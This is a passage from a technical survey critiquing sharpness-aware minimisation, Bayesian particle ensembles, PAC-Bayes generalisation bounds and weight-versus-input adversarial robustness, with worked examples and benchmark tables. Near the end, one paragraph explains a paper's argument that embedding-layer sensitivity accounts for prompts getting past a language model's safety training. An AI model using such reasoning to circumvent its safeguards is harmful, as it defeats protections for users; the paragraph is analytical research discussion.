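As printed, the price may hardly restrain the adversary. The uphill move starts at θᵢ itself, and if c is the squared distance, its gradient there is zero. A single step is then equally long at any price. Pham and colleagues also describe ρ as the step size of this move, which would make the experiments closer to SAM with a fixed radius than to the dual with a learned price. (The printed update for μᵢ also starts from λ, where it should start from μᵢ.)

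### Moving particles with a shared function

Truong, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization with Flat Hilbert Bayesian Inference*, make the particles interact in weight space instead. Their method, FHBI, builds on Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves m particles towards a posterior p(θ|S), where S is the training set. A single function gives the direction of movement at every point:

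$$f(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[k(\theta_j,\theta)\,\nabla\log p(\theta_j|S)+\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta)\Big]$$

The kernel k is 1 when two networks coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term moves each particle along a weighted average of all the particles' gradients, with nearby particles weighted more heavily. The second term pushes the particles apart.

Suppose two particles are one-weight networks with weights 0 and 1, the kernel is exp(−distance²/2), and the log posterior has slopes of 2 and −1 at those weights. The kernel between the particles is 0.61. The function gives the first particle an update direction of ½(2 − 0.61 − 0.61) = 0.39 and the second ½(1.21 − 1 + 0.61) = 0.41. The second particle moves right even though its own slope points left, because its neighbour's slope and the repulsion together outweigh its own slope.

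FHBI's adversary perturbs this function, searching a ball of radius ρ in the kernel's function space for the perturbation that most increases the KL divergence from the particles' distribution to the posterior. To a first approximation, the best perturbation points opposite to f, so it moves particles towards higher loss and towards each other. The learner then computes the loss gradients at the perturbed positions and uses them to update the original particles. The method reduces to SVGD when ρ = 0 and to SAM when there is only one particle.

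The printed algorithm differs from this derivation in two ways. It moves every particle by the full length ρ, whereas the derivation limits the size of the function as a whole. It also computes the gradient at each neighbour's position plus the *receiving* particle's perturbation. This takes m² gradients for m particles, so four particles need 16 gradients instead of the four the derivation requires.

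How much the particles interact depends on the kernel's width σ. If σ is 1 and two particles are 5 apart, a standard Gaussian kernel gives a value of about 0.000004, so they train almost independently. In a model with 300,000 trainable weights, two particles are 5 apart if their weights differ by only about 0.009 each. On CIFAR-100, Truong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.1% at σ = 0.1, 74.1% at 1.2 and 69.2% at 2.5. Since the width affects accuracy, the particles probably stay close enough to interact, which may limit how different they can become.

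### Both methods on one benchmark

Pham et al. and Truong et al. both tested on VTAB-1K, a set of 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled training examples each. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, through LoRA and used four particles for the Bayesian methods. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the tasks. "Natural" tasks use everyday photographs, "specialised" tasks use medical and satellite images, and "structured" tasks involve predicting things such as counts and distances.

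| Method | Natural | Specialised | Structured | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with AdamW | 79.1 | 84.3 | 59.8 | 72.0 |
| SAM | 80.1 | 83.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.3 | 83.9 | 47.8 | 67.0 |
| SVGD | 79.8 | 84.6 | 56.3 | 70.9 |
| BayesTune | 79.9 | 84.9 | 59.3 | 72.3 |
| IBDR | 82.2 | 86.0 | 60.3 | 73.8 |
| FHBI | 82.4 | 86.8 | 60.3 | 74.0 |

FHBI beats BayesTune, the best of its nine baselines, by 1.7 points. The other four are full fine-tuning at 65.6%, the sharpness-aware posterior at 68.1%, SGLD at 70.4% and SADA-JEM, a sharpness-aware energy-based method, at 72.1%. FHBI also has the lowest average calibration error at 0.12, compared with 0.14 for IBDR, 0.16 for SAM and 0.17 for AdamW.

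Pham and colleagues report an average of 68.4% for ordinary LoRA, but its 19 scores average 72.0%, which is also the figure Truong and colleagues give for the same scores. IBDR therefore leads ordinary LoRA by 1.8 points, not 5.2.

The deep ensemble is a poor baseline. It averages the predictions of separately trained networks, yet it scores 46.6% on one counting task where a single LoRA network scores 82.9%. Averaging should not cause such a loss, so the ensemble's members were probably badly trained. Neither benchmark table includes the obvious alternative, an ensemble of four networks trained separately with AdamW or SAM and tuned as carefully as the new methods. The tuning for FHBI covered a grid of 45 settings for each task.

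#### What the interaction contributes

The ablations give mixed evidence. On the four specialised tasks, increasing the number of IBDR particles from one to four raises average accuracy from 83.4% to 86.0%, and using eight raises it to 86.4%. One of these tasks, Patch Camelyon, is to detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour. The divergence term is zero with only two labels, yet accuracy on this task still rises from 82.4% to 85.1%, so this gain must come from something else, such as averaging.

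Pham and colleagues tested the divergence term by changing α from 0 to 0.02. On DTD, a texture dataset, this raised accuracy by 4.5 points at ρ = 0.03 but only 1.1 at ρ = 0.05. With the best radius chosen for each α, the gain was 2.5 points on DTD and 1.7 on DMLab, a set of images from a 3D game. These gains are useful, but IBDR's best DTD result without the term was 69.2%, below the 71.4% of a single SAM network, so much of the term's benefit there may come from making up for a weak starting point.

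Truong and colleagues compared FHBI with SVGD by tracking four particles on KITTI, a task about distances to vehicles. FHBI kept each particle in a flatter region and made the particles' gradients point in more varied directions. But an ensemble benefits from varied predictions, which varied gradients don't guarantee. FHBI's accuracy on KITTI is 80.4%, only half a percentage point above SVGD's.

The language experiments have a similar gap. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights on six sets of commonsense questions but included no SAM baseline, so the results don't separate the adversary's contribution from that of the particles. IBDR averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for BLoB, a Bayesian version of LoRA, and 77.7% for ordinary training. Its calibration error was slightly higher than BLoB's (12.3% against 12.1%). If the model chooses only among the listed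 answers, the divergence term is also zero on the two-answer tasks, WinoGrande and BoolQ. IBDR still beats BLoB by 1.6 points on the smaller WinoGrande set.

### When separately trained SAM networks suffice

Separately trained SAM networks are the sensible default for a wide network trained from scratch. Their random starts already lead them to different solutions, and the trade-off that Lu and colleagues measured is weaker in wide networks. They are also simpler to train, because each member can run on its own machine at any time and a failed run doesn't affect the others, whereas IBDR and FHBI need all the particles together at every step. Four IBDR particles took about three times as long per epoch as one. Both kinds of ensemble have to run several networks for every prediction.

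A developer can check the default by training two ensembles of the same size, one with SAM and one without, and comparing their errors on held-out data that resembles the intended use. If the SAM ensemble has the lower error, a fall in the improvement rate is no reason to change anything. If its members are better but the ensemble is not, a smaller radius is the easiest change to try, followed by SharpBalance. Both changes are most likely to matter for narrow or heavily pruned networks.

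There is more reason to try an explicit interaction between members when fine-tuning, because they all start from the same pretrained weights and have little data to make them diverge. SAM is still not a safe default. On VTAB-1K, it scored 1.0 point higher than AdamW on natural images but 3.8 points lower on structured tasks, so it may make sense to build an ensemble without an adversary first.

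## Checking what the generalisation guarantees show

A developer wants to know how the centre distribution will do on new examples, whichever form it takes. Several methods come with a theorem that gives an upper limit on L_𝒟(θ), the expected loss of θ on a new example from the source that produced the training set. Most of these theorems are PAC-Bayes bounds.

### What a PAC-Bayes bound promises

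Training loss underestimates the loss on new examples because training picks a network for its low loss on the training examples. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 networks and keeps the one with the lowest training loss. Part of that low loss is luck, but with 50,000 training examples, luck is unlikely to have lowered the loss of any of the 1,000 networks by much.

A PAC-Bayes bound extends this reasoning to distributions over networks. The developer fixes a prior P before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every distribution Q then satisfies

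$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_S(\theta)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

for any loss between 0 and 1. Foret and colleagues start from this version, which they credit to McAllester (1999). The square root is the complexity term, the allowance for luck. If P gives 1,000 networks equal probability and Q picks one of them, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is then 0.014.

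The training examples must be independent and come from the same source as the new ones, so the bound doesn't cover data from a hospital with a different scanner. The loss must be bounded, which excludes negative log-likelihood, since it can be arbitrarily large, but allows the error rate. The prior P must not depend on the training data, since otherwise the developer could set P equal to Q and make the complexity penalty zero.

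### A worst case that only loosens the bound

An ambiguity set around Q contains Q, so the worst-case training loss is never below the ordinary expected training loss. The ordinary bound therefore still holds if the expected training loss in it is replaced with the worst-case training loss.

Pham and colleagues prove their Theorem 4.1 in exactly this way. For K particles drawn independently from Q, a training set of N examples and a loss of at most L, it states

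$$L_{\mathcal D}(Q^K)\;\le\;\sup_{\tilde Q:\,W_c(\tilde Q,\,Q^K)\le\rho}L_S(\tilde Q)\;+\;L\sqrt{\frac{K\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with the first term written in its dual form. Q^K is the joint distribution of the K particles. The proof first derives the ordinary bound for Q^K and then substitutes the maximum over the ball. The complexity term stays the same, so the adversary makes the bound looser and contributes nothing else.

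Suppose posterior A has an expected training loss of 0.10 and a worst-case loss of 0.30, while posterior B has 0.12 and 0.15, and the complexity term is 0.22 for both. The ordinary bound limits the loss on new data to 0.32 for A and 0.34 for B. The worst-case bound gives higher limits, 0.52 for A and 0.37 for B, and reverses their order, so it seems to favour the flatter B.

The ordinary bound would also remain true with any other non-negative quantity added to it, such as the square of the network's first weight. A theorem of this kind shows that training against the adversary lowers a valid bound. It can't explain why the method would beat ordinary variational training, for which the same proof gives a tighter bound. The same holds for any ambiguity set that contains Q, including the balls that OT-MDR uses.

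#### How large the complexity term is

With 50,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 5,000, a loss of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is √(5,003/100,000), or about 0.22, for one particle and √(20,003/100,000), or about 0.45, for four. Adding particles weakens the guarantee, although it improved accuracy in the experiments by Pham and colleagues.

Most of that increase is avoidable. Without the diversity term, the average loss of four independent draws from Q has the same expectation as the loss of one, so the one-particle bound already covers it. The diversity term lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.02, so handling it separately adds at most 0.02, for a total of 0.24 instead of 0.45.

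The proof also has a small gap. The inequality it starts from holds only for a constant β chosen in advance, but the proof sets β from KL(Q‖P), which depends on the outcome of training. Using McAllester's version, which doesn't need β, changes the one-particle figure only from 0.2237 to 0.2239.

A KL divergence of 5,000 is very low for these methods. Pham and colleagues use a standard Gaussian prior and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight. Even if every mean stays at zero, each weight adds 1.81 to the KL divergence, so fewer than 2,800 weights bring it to 5,000. (Their printed formula gives 1.20 per weight because it has σ where σ² belongs.) For a LoRA correction with 300,000 weights, four particles and the 1,000 training examples of a VTAB-1K task, the complexity term is about 33, so the bound guarantees nothing about a loss that cannot exceed 1.

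### SAM's bound needs the neighbourhood but not the maximum

Because a point mass has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, the ordinary bound gives no limit for SAM's single network, and Foret and colleagues have to bring in the surrounding networks. Their proof has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to θ. The result is a distribution Q with a finite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior centred at zero.
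2. Apply the ordinary bound to Q. The best width for the prior depends on the length of θ, and so on the data. Foret and colleagues therefore fix a list of widths beforehand and allot each one a share of the failure probability δ.
3. Scale the noise so that its length is at most ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. The average training loss under the noise is then at most the highest loss in the ball plus 1/√n.
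4. Assume that the noise does not lower the expected loss on new data, so θ itself does at least as well there as the noisy networks do on average.

With D weights, and leaving out smaller terms, the result is

$$L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\;\lesssim\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L_S(\theta+\epsilon)+\sqrt{\frac{D\,\log\!\big(1+\|\theta\|^2/\rho^2\big)}{n-1}}$$

Foret and colleagues expect the assumption in step 4 to hold at the end of training, though not for every θ. When the noise is small, the slopes cancel out, so the assumption amounts to requiring that the curvatures of the loss on new data sum to at least zero.

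Flatness matters in this bound, unlike in the bound for particles. In a flat region, one can add more noise before the training loss rises, which lowers the KL divergence. If the prior is wide, making the noise ten times as wide lowers the KL divergence by about 2.3 per weight. But this argument concerns the average loss under random noise. The maximum appears only in step 3, where it replaces that average and loosens the bound.

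The replacement can be extremely loose. In the earlier WideResNet example, with 36.5 million weights, the worst perturbation raises the loss about 730,000 times as much as random noise of the same length. Following the tighter version of the theorem would mean training with random noise added to the weights. Foret and colleagues tried this with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using random perturbations of a fixed length, and adversarial perturbations gave better accuracy. The comparison puts random noise at a disadvantage, since it needs a much greater length to have a similar effect, but the theorem still doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations would do better.

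The bound is also too loose to be informative at realistic values. According to Foret and colleagues, it exceeds 1 whenever ‖θ‖² is above ρ²(exp(4n/D) − 1). For the WideResNet and 50,000 examples, that happens once the weight vector is longer than 7.4% of the radius ρ. If a typical weight has size 0.02, the vector is about 121 long, and with ρ = 0.1 the complexity term is about 102.

A bound that is far too high could still rank networks or settings correctly, but this one is a poor guide to choosing the radius. Doubling ρ to 0.2 lowers the complexity term by 5, to about 97, while the worst-case loss can rise by at most 1. The bound therefore keeps falling as the radius doubles, until the radius exceeds the length of the weight vector. In practice, Foret and colleagues replace the complexity term with ordinary weight decay instead of minimising the bound itself, because the term's exact form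 depends heavily on details of the proof.

### The bound for a sharpness-aware posterior

Theorem 3.2 of *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* extends SAM's bound to a distribution Q over networks. It assumes that the weights, inputs and labels come from compact (closed and bounded) sets, and that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not lower the expected loss on new data, averaged over Q. The proof adds noise to every network in Q, applies the ordinary bound to this smoothed distribution, and then replaces the average loss under the noise with the worst nearby loss. As with SAM, the proof needs the noise, while the final replacement only loosens the bound.

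The complexity term depends on R, the length of the longest allowed weight vector, and not on Q, so it is the same for a narrow posterior, a wide one and a single network. Since some single network always has a worst-case loss at least as low as that of Q, the theorem gives no reason to train a distribution. The KL term in the training objective comes from the Bayesian problem the paper started with.

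For the WideResNet, the number of weights alone makes the complexity term at least √(36.5 million/200,000), or 13.5. The bound also includes a term that comes from how the proof handles infinitely many possible networks. It replaces each network with the nearest point of a finite set, at most n^(−1/(2D)) away, and adds twice the largest change in loss that such a move can cause. With 50,000 examples and 36.5 million weights, this distance is 0.9999999, about ten times the usual radius. Halving it would take 2^(73 million) training examples, a number with about 22 million digits. The term vanishes as n grows to infinity, as the theorem states, but no real dataset is large enough to make it noticeably smaller.

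The write-up also contains some errors. The full statement in the appendix has an extra L_S(Q) on the right-hand side. The last line for discrete distributions replaces the worst-case loss with L_S(Q), which is smaller, so the inequality no longer follows. The theorem needs only the preceding line. The proof also makes the prior's width depend on which networks Q contains. Choosing the width from R instead would fix this without weakening the final bound, because that bound already uses R.

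### The claim for an intermediate tilt

Li and colleagues offer a different kind of bound for tilted SAM. Theirs has no prior and no KL divergence. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and M and combines two facts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent losses can stray from its expected value, and a lemma gives a minimum for the gap between the tilted loss Lᵗ and the plain average over perturbations:

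$$L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)-L^t(\theta)\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}-V_t+L_S(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[L_S(\theta+\epsilon)],\qquad V_t=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon\big(e^{tL_S(\theta+\epsilon)}\big)}{2t\,e^{2tM}}$$

V_t approaches zero as the tilt t goes to zero or infinity, and is positive in between. Li and colleagues conclude that some intermediate t gives the tightest bound.

The left-hand side, however, is the loss on new data *minus* the tilted training loss. A larger tilt raises the tilted loss, which shrinks the difference without improving the network. Moving Lᵗ to the other side shows what the theorem says about new data:

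$$L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\;\le\;L_S(\theta)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\Big\{L^t(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[L_S(\theta+\epsilon)]-V_t\Big\}$$

The part in braces is never negative, by the same lemma. The bound is Hoeffding's inequality for the unperturbed network plus slack that vanishes as t goes to 0.

Suppose half of the perturbed networks have a loss of 0 and the other half have a loss of 1, with M = 1. The bound on the difference is tightest near t = 1.25. The bound on the loss for new data is 0.07 looser than Hoeffding's at t = 1 and 0.34 looser at t = 5.

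Li and colleagues also argue that tilted SAM's solution can have a smaller limit than ordinary training's. Their condition is that Lᵗ − V_t at the tilted solution is no higher than the ordinary solution's training loss. But Lᵗ − V_t is at least the average loss of the perturbed networks, and the ordinary solution by definition has the lowest training loss, so the condition can hold only as an equality.

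Another problem affects every value of t. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen before the data, but Li and colleagues call their result uniform without adding the complexity term that trained networks require. With no perturbation, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, their formula would limit the gap between training and test error to 0.6 percentage points. Their normally trained ResNet-18 has an average training loss of 0.128 on CIFAR-100. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so the network gets at most 19% of the training images wrong. Its test error is 28.6%, which makes the gap more than 9 percentage points.

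### Does low sharpness predict good results?

Since the theorems don't explain the gains, the case for flatness depends on experiments. Even if flat networks do better on new data and these methods find flat networks, flatness may not be the reason for the gains, so each of these three claims needs separate evidence.

An early large study supported the idea that flat networks generalise better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks with varied settings and checked dozens of measures against the gap between training and test performance. Measures based on sharpness were among the most successful.

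Two papers from 2023 weakened that conclusion. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues used versions of sharpness that rescaling does not affect, which answers the best-known objection to the older measures. They tested networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as fine-tuned image and language models. Sharpness did not correlate well with test performance. It mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt depending on the task. In several cases, sharper fine-tuned models did better on data from a different source.

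In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma studied two-layer ReLU networks, which are small enough for proofs, and found three outcomes, depending on the architecture and the data. In some cases, flatness provably guarantees good performance on new data. In others, some of the flattest networks do badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail too. In the remaining cases, some of the flattest networks do badly but the algorithms still find good ones, so something other than low sharpness must explain their success.

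One defence of flatness is that these comparisons use the wrong measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues partly agree, because their analysis of simple models suggests that the right measure depends on the data. But a developer would need to know the right measure in advance. Li and colleagues recommend tilted SAM for problems "where flatness helps generalization", but call the theoretical link an open problem. That advice is hard to use without a way to recognise such problems beforehand.

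A better defence is that networks trained with many different settings differ in too many ways, and that one should hold the architecture, data and most of the recipe fixed. Li and colleagues provided such a comparison in 2025, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| | Ordinary | SAM | Tilted SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 342 | 233 | 141 |
| Training loss | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.176 |
| Test loss | 0.930 | 0.741 | 0.716 |
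| Test accuracy (%) | 71.4 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

Flatter networks have higher training losses and lower test losses, as the flatness account predicts. But the comparison covers only three training methods, so any other property that puts them in the same order would fit the results equally well. *Flat Minima and Generalization*, also from 2025, gives convex counterexamples which show that flatter minima do not always generalise better.

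### Whether flatness is the reason for the gains

There is good evidence, including the table above, that these methods lower curvature. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* also measured ensembles of WideResNets on CIFAR-100. Training the members with SAM lowered the logarithm of the largest curvature from 4.64 to 4.01, which is a 47% drop in curvature if the logarithm is natural. However, these are raw curvatures, which can fall through rescaling alone.

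The size of the drop in curvature is a poor guide to the gain in accuracy. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, going from ordinary training to SAM cuts the largest curvature by 32% and adds 5.1 points of accuracy. Going from SAM to tilted SAM cuts it by another 39% but adds only 1.3 points. Returns may be diminishing, or the lower curvature may be a by-product of whatever improves accuracy.

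Strengthening the adversary is a more direct check. If SAM helps because it trains against the worst nearby loss, finding that loss more accurately should help more. Foret and colleagues trained WideResNets with one to five uphill steps per update, repeating the training 20 times for each number of steps. On CIFAR-10, the five-step search found far more sharpness than the one-step search (2.26 against 0.17), but the test error was 2.77% with both. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 16.72% with one step to 16.60% with five. Foret and colleagues consider this difference statistically significant, but it is tiny compared with SAM's gain over ordinary training.

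Weight decay may also account for some of the gains. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* trained its flat ensemble with and without a penalty on squared weights:

| Ensemble | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.04 | 0.696 | 0.048 |
| Flat, with penalty | 84.52 | 0.564 | 0.019 |
| Flat, without penalty | 83.80 | 0.703 | 0.059 |

Without the penalty, about half of the accuracy gain disappears, and NLL and ECE are slightly worse than for the ordinary ensemble. The paper nevertheless describes this version as better than the ordinary one. The penalty itself may produce much of the improvement, or growing weights may have weakened the adversary when the penalty was removed. The curvature of the third ensemble would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

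A proper test would hold flatness fixed and vary the method. A developer could train ordinary networks at several learning rates and select those that match a SAM network in training loss and in a sharpness measure that rescaling doesn't affect. If the SAM network still has a lower test error, flatness as measured this way cannot be the whole explanation. If the difference disappears, a well-chosen learning rate might provide the same benefit with half the computation per step.

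## Testing what the trained model withstands

Bounds and curvature measurements are indirect evidence of robustness. A more direct test is to change a trained model's inputs or weights and measure how much worse it performs. SAM's adversary changes only the weights, so any protection against changed inputs has to carry over from training against changed weights.

### How an input change becomes a weight change

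Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If x changes by δ, the layer outputs W(x + δ). A change Δ to the weights gives the same output for the original input:

$$\Delta=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2},\qquad\text{because}\qquad (W+\Delta)x=Wx+W\delta\,\frac{x^\top x}{\|x\|^2}=W(x+\delta)$$

The smallest change Δ to the weights W that has the same effect as changing the input x by δ has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. For example, if x = (3, 4), δ = (0.1, 0) and W is the identity matrix, Δ has length 0.1/5 = 0.02. The later layers receive the same numbers whether the weights or the input change, so a network whose loss on this example stays low under every weight change of length 0.02 also withstands this input change.

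But Δ depends on x, so someone who alters images can alter each one differently, while SAM's adversary chooses one weight change for a whole batch. Suppose that for each of 50,000 training images, there is a weight change that raises that image's loss by 10 and leaves the other losses unchanged. Each change raises the average training loss by only 0.0002, so SAM's adversary gains little from any of them. An attacker could still raise the loss on every image by 10. Computing SAM's perturbations on smaller groups of examples brings its adversary closer to one that can treat each image separately.

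The two adversaries can also make different changes. SAM's adversary can change the weights in any layer, and many of its changes match no change to the input. Most input changes also have no exact counterpart among changes to the first-layer weights of a convolutional network, because the network reuses the same few weights at every position in the image. With 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels, that layer has 432 weights, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 values.

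Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turn the link into a bound. For a network with a single output f,

$$\|\nabla_x f\|\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

so an output that barely reacts to the first-layer weights barely reacts to the input either, provided W is not too large and x not too small. If the network fits every training example exactly under a squared loss, the sum of the curvatures equals the average squared gradient of f with respect to all the weights. A flat minimum then limits the average sensitivity to the inputs, at least at the training examples.

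The limit on the squared sensitivity depends heavily on the size of W. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by ab, let a be the first layer. The limit is then a²(a² + b²), which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (10, 0.1). The true squared sensitivity is 1 at both points, because ab = 1 and the function is the same.

Ma and Ying count convolutional networks among those with the required structure, but the inequality requires every entry of W to vary freely. For example, a network could apply the same weight w to two pixels and output w(x₁ − x₂). At x = (1, 1), changing w leaves the output at zero, but raising x₁ alone changes it at rate w. Sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the input may still often be linked in practice. Ma and Ying varied the learning rate and batch size and found a strong correlation between the two, both for a fully connected network and for VGG-11,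 a convolutional network.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, reverse the argument. They argue that if a small change to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, breaks a language model, some change to the input must have the same effect. They use this to explain why prompts can get past a model's safety training. The algebra is right, but the matching input need not be text that anyone could type. It might consist of 0.03 of one word and −0.01 of another.

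Flatness also protects only the immediate surroundings of an example. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) show that it implies local but not global adversarial robustness. They also point to regions where the model is confidently wrong. A classifier that assigns 99.9% probability to a wrong label hardly reacts to small changes, so a flatness measurement there would look reassuring despite the error.

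### Corrupted images

Most changes to real images are not attacks. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* tested PreResNet-164 models on it after training them on clean images, averaging the predictions of 30 networks drawn from each posterior:

| Corruption | Accuracy (%), SWAG | Accuracy (%), flat SWAG | ECE, SWAG | ECE, flat SWAG |
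|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 74.02 | 75.08 | 0.0958 | 0.0078 |
| Blur | 91.03 | 90.93 | 0.0202 | 0.0273 |
| Weather | 89.42 | 89.11 | 0.0272 | 0.0240 |
| Digital and other | 86.93 | 87.19 | 0.0384 | 0.0209 |
| Average | 85.35 | 85.58 | 0.0454 | 0.0200 |

Flat SWAG raises average accuracy on corrupted images by 0.23 points. It gains almost as much on clean images (0.22 points, from 96.03% to 96.25%), so there is no sign of extra protection against corruption. The whole gain on corrupted images comes from the noise corruptions, and accuracy on the other three groups of corruptions falls by 0.05 points on average. The table doesn't give the spread across training runs, which could easily be larger than these differences.

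The calibration error more than halves, but noise accounts for 87% of that fall too. The averages also hide a pattern across the paper's 18 individual corruptions: the flat version is worse calibrated than SWAG on all eight where SWAG's accuracy is above 90%, and better calibrated on all ten where it is lower. Lower confidence alone would produce this pattern, because overconfidence is greatest on the hardest images. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the two versions have about the same calibration error on clean images (0.0053 and 0.0056).

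### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial training defends a model against deliberate attacks by training it on the worst small alteration of each example. The resulting robustness often doesn't carry over to new data. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Under attack, the model classified 84% of the training images correctly but only 43% of the test images.

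They noticed that the gap widened as the loss on attacked images became sharper in weight space. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation or AWP, therefore gives the adversary both moves:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\;\max_{\|x_n'-x_n\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_n'),y_n\big)$$

The inner adversary alters each image separately, while the outer adversary chooses a single weight change v for all of them. In each layer l, the length of that change can be at most a fixed fraction γ of the length of the layer's weights, so multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't weaken the outer adversary. The main experiments use γ = 0.005. For the WideResNet in the earlier estimate, whose weight vector has length 121, this allows a total change of about 0.6, compared with SAM's usual 0.1.

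Each training step finds the altered images with ten gradient steps, then updates the weights on those images as SAM would. This adds one gradient to the roughly eleven that adversarial training already computes per training step. Wu and colleagues measured an overhead of about 8%.

They added AWP to five forms of adversarial training. The test allowed changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel value and used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

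| Method | Under attack | Under attack, with AWP | Clean | Clean, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 86.07 | 85.57 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 84.65 | 85.36 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 84.17 | 84.43 |
| Pre-training on extra data | 54.92 | 57.39 | 87.89 | 88.33 |
| RST, with unlabelled data | 59.53 | 60.05 | 89.69 | 88.25 |

The gain under attack averages 2.1 points, and standard deviations over five runs are below 0.4. This is good evidence that a weight adversary helps here. But Wu and colleagues report the highest robustness that any checkpoint reached, so the figures in both columns are probably slightly too high.

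Much of AWP's benefit seems to come from preventing overfitting. In the AWP paper's ResNet-18 experiments, plain adversarial training reached 52.8% accuracy against a weaker attack at its best epoch but fell to 44.4% by the last, while training with AWP went from 55.4% to 54.7%. AWP therefore adds 10.3 points if training runs to the end but only 2.6 if it stops at the best epoch. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about overfitting. It also reports that large weight perturbations significantly lower adversarial robustness, and suggests that defending against them takes up capacity that the network would otherwise use against altered inputs.

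Random weight changes had to be as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as AWP did at γ = 0.005, which made them 200 times larger than AWP's changes. Changes of that size made training so hard that robustness fell.

### SAM without adversarial inputs

SAM alone gives some protection against attacks, but much less than training on altered images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) compared the two on CIFAR-100 in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, using an attack that could change an image by a total length of at most 32/255, or about 0.13. The test that Wu and colleagues used allows up to 1.7.

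| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, image changes up to 16/255 long | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, image changes up to 128/255 long | 64.2 | 57.5 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise a rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with Adam, and ordinary SGD is the closer comparison. They suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy has priority, since adversarial training can lower it a lot. Mild adversarial training weakens that case, because its accuracy under attack is more than double that of SAM at ρ = 0.4, while its clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower. SAM still takes far less compute to train, but its benefit varies between networks. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack by 11.9 points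 for a ResNet-18 but by only 2.4 points for a WideResNet.

Their theory also predicts that SAM has a small effect. They study a linear classifier with one strong input feature, which is usually right and too large for an attacker to flip, and many weak features, each with an average signal of η, which an attacker can flip easily. Adversarial training with input changes of size ε multiplies the relative weight on the strong feature by η/(η − ε). SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε², where ε is now the size of the weight change. With η = 0.1, adversarial training with an input change of 0.05 doubles the relative weight on the strong feature, while SAM with a weight change of 0.1 raises it by about 0.7%.

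The same paper reports that adversarial training does much worse than SAM on corrupted images, with average accuracies of 15.7% for one version of adversarial training and 32.6% for SAM. These figures need checking, because the paper reports only 34.9% for ordinary training, while the SWAG ensembles above reach 85% on the same family of corruptions. The numbers would be more plausible as error rates, in which case the ranking would reverse.

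### Rounding and hardware faults

When the weights change after training, the adversary's move can actually happen. The first question is then what kind of weight change to expect.

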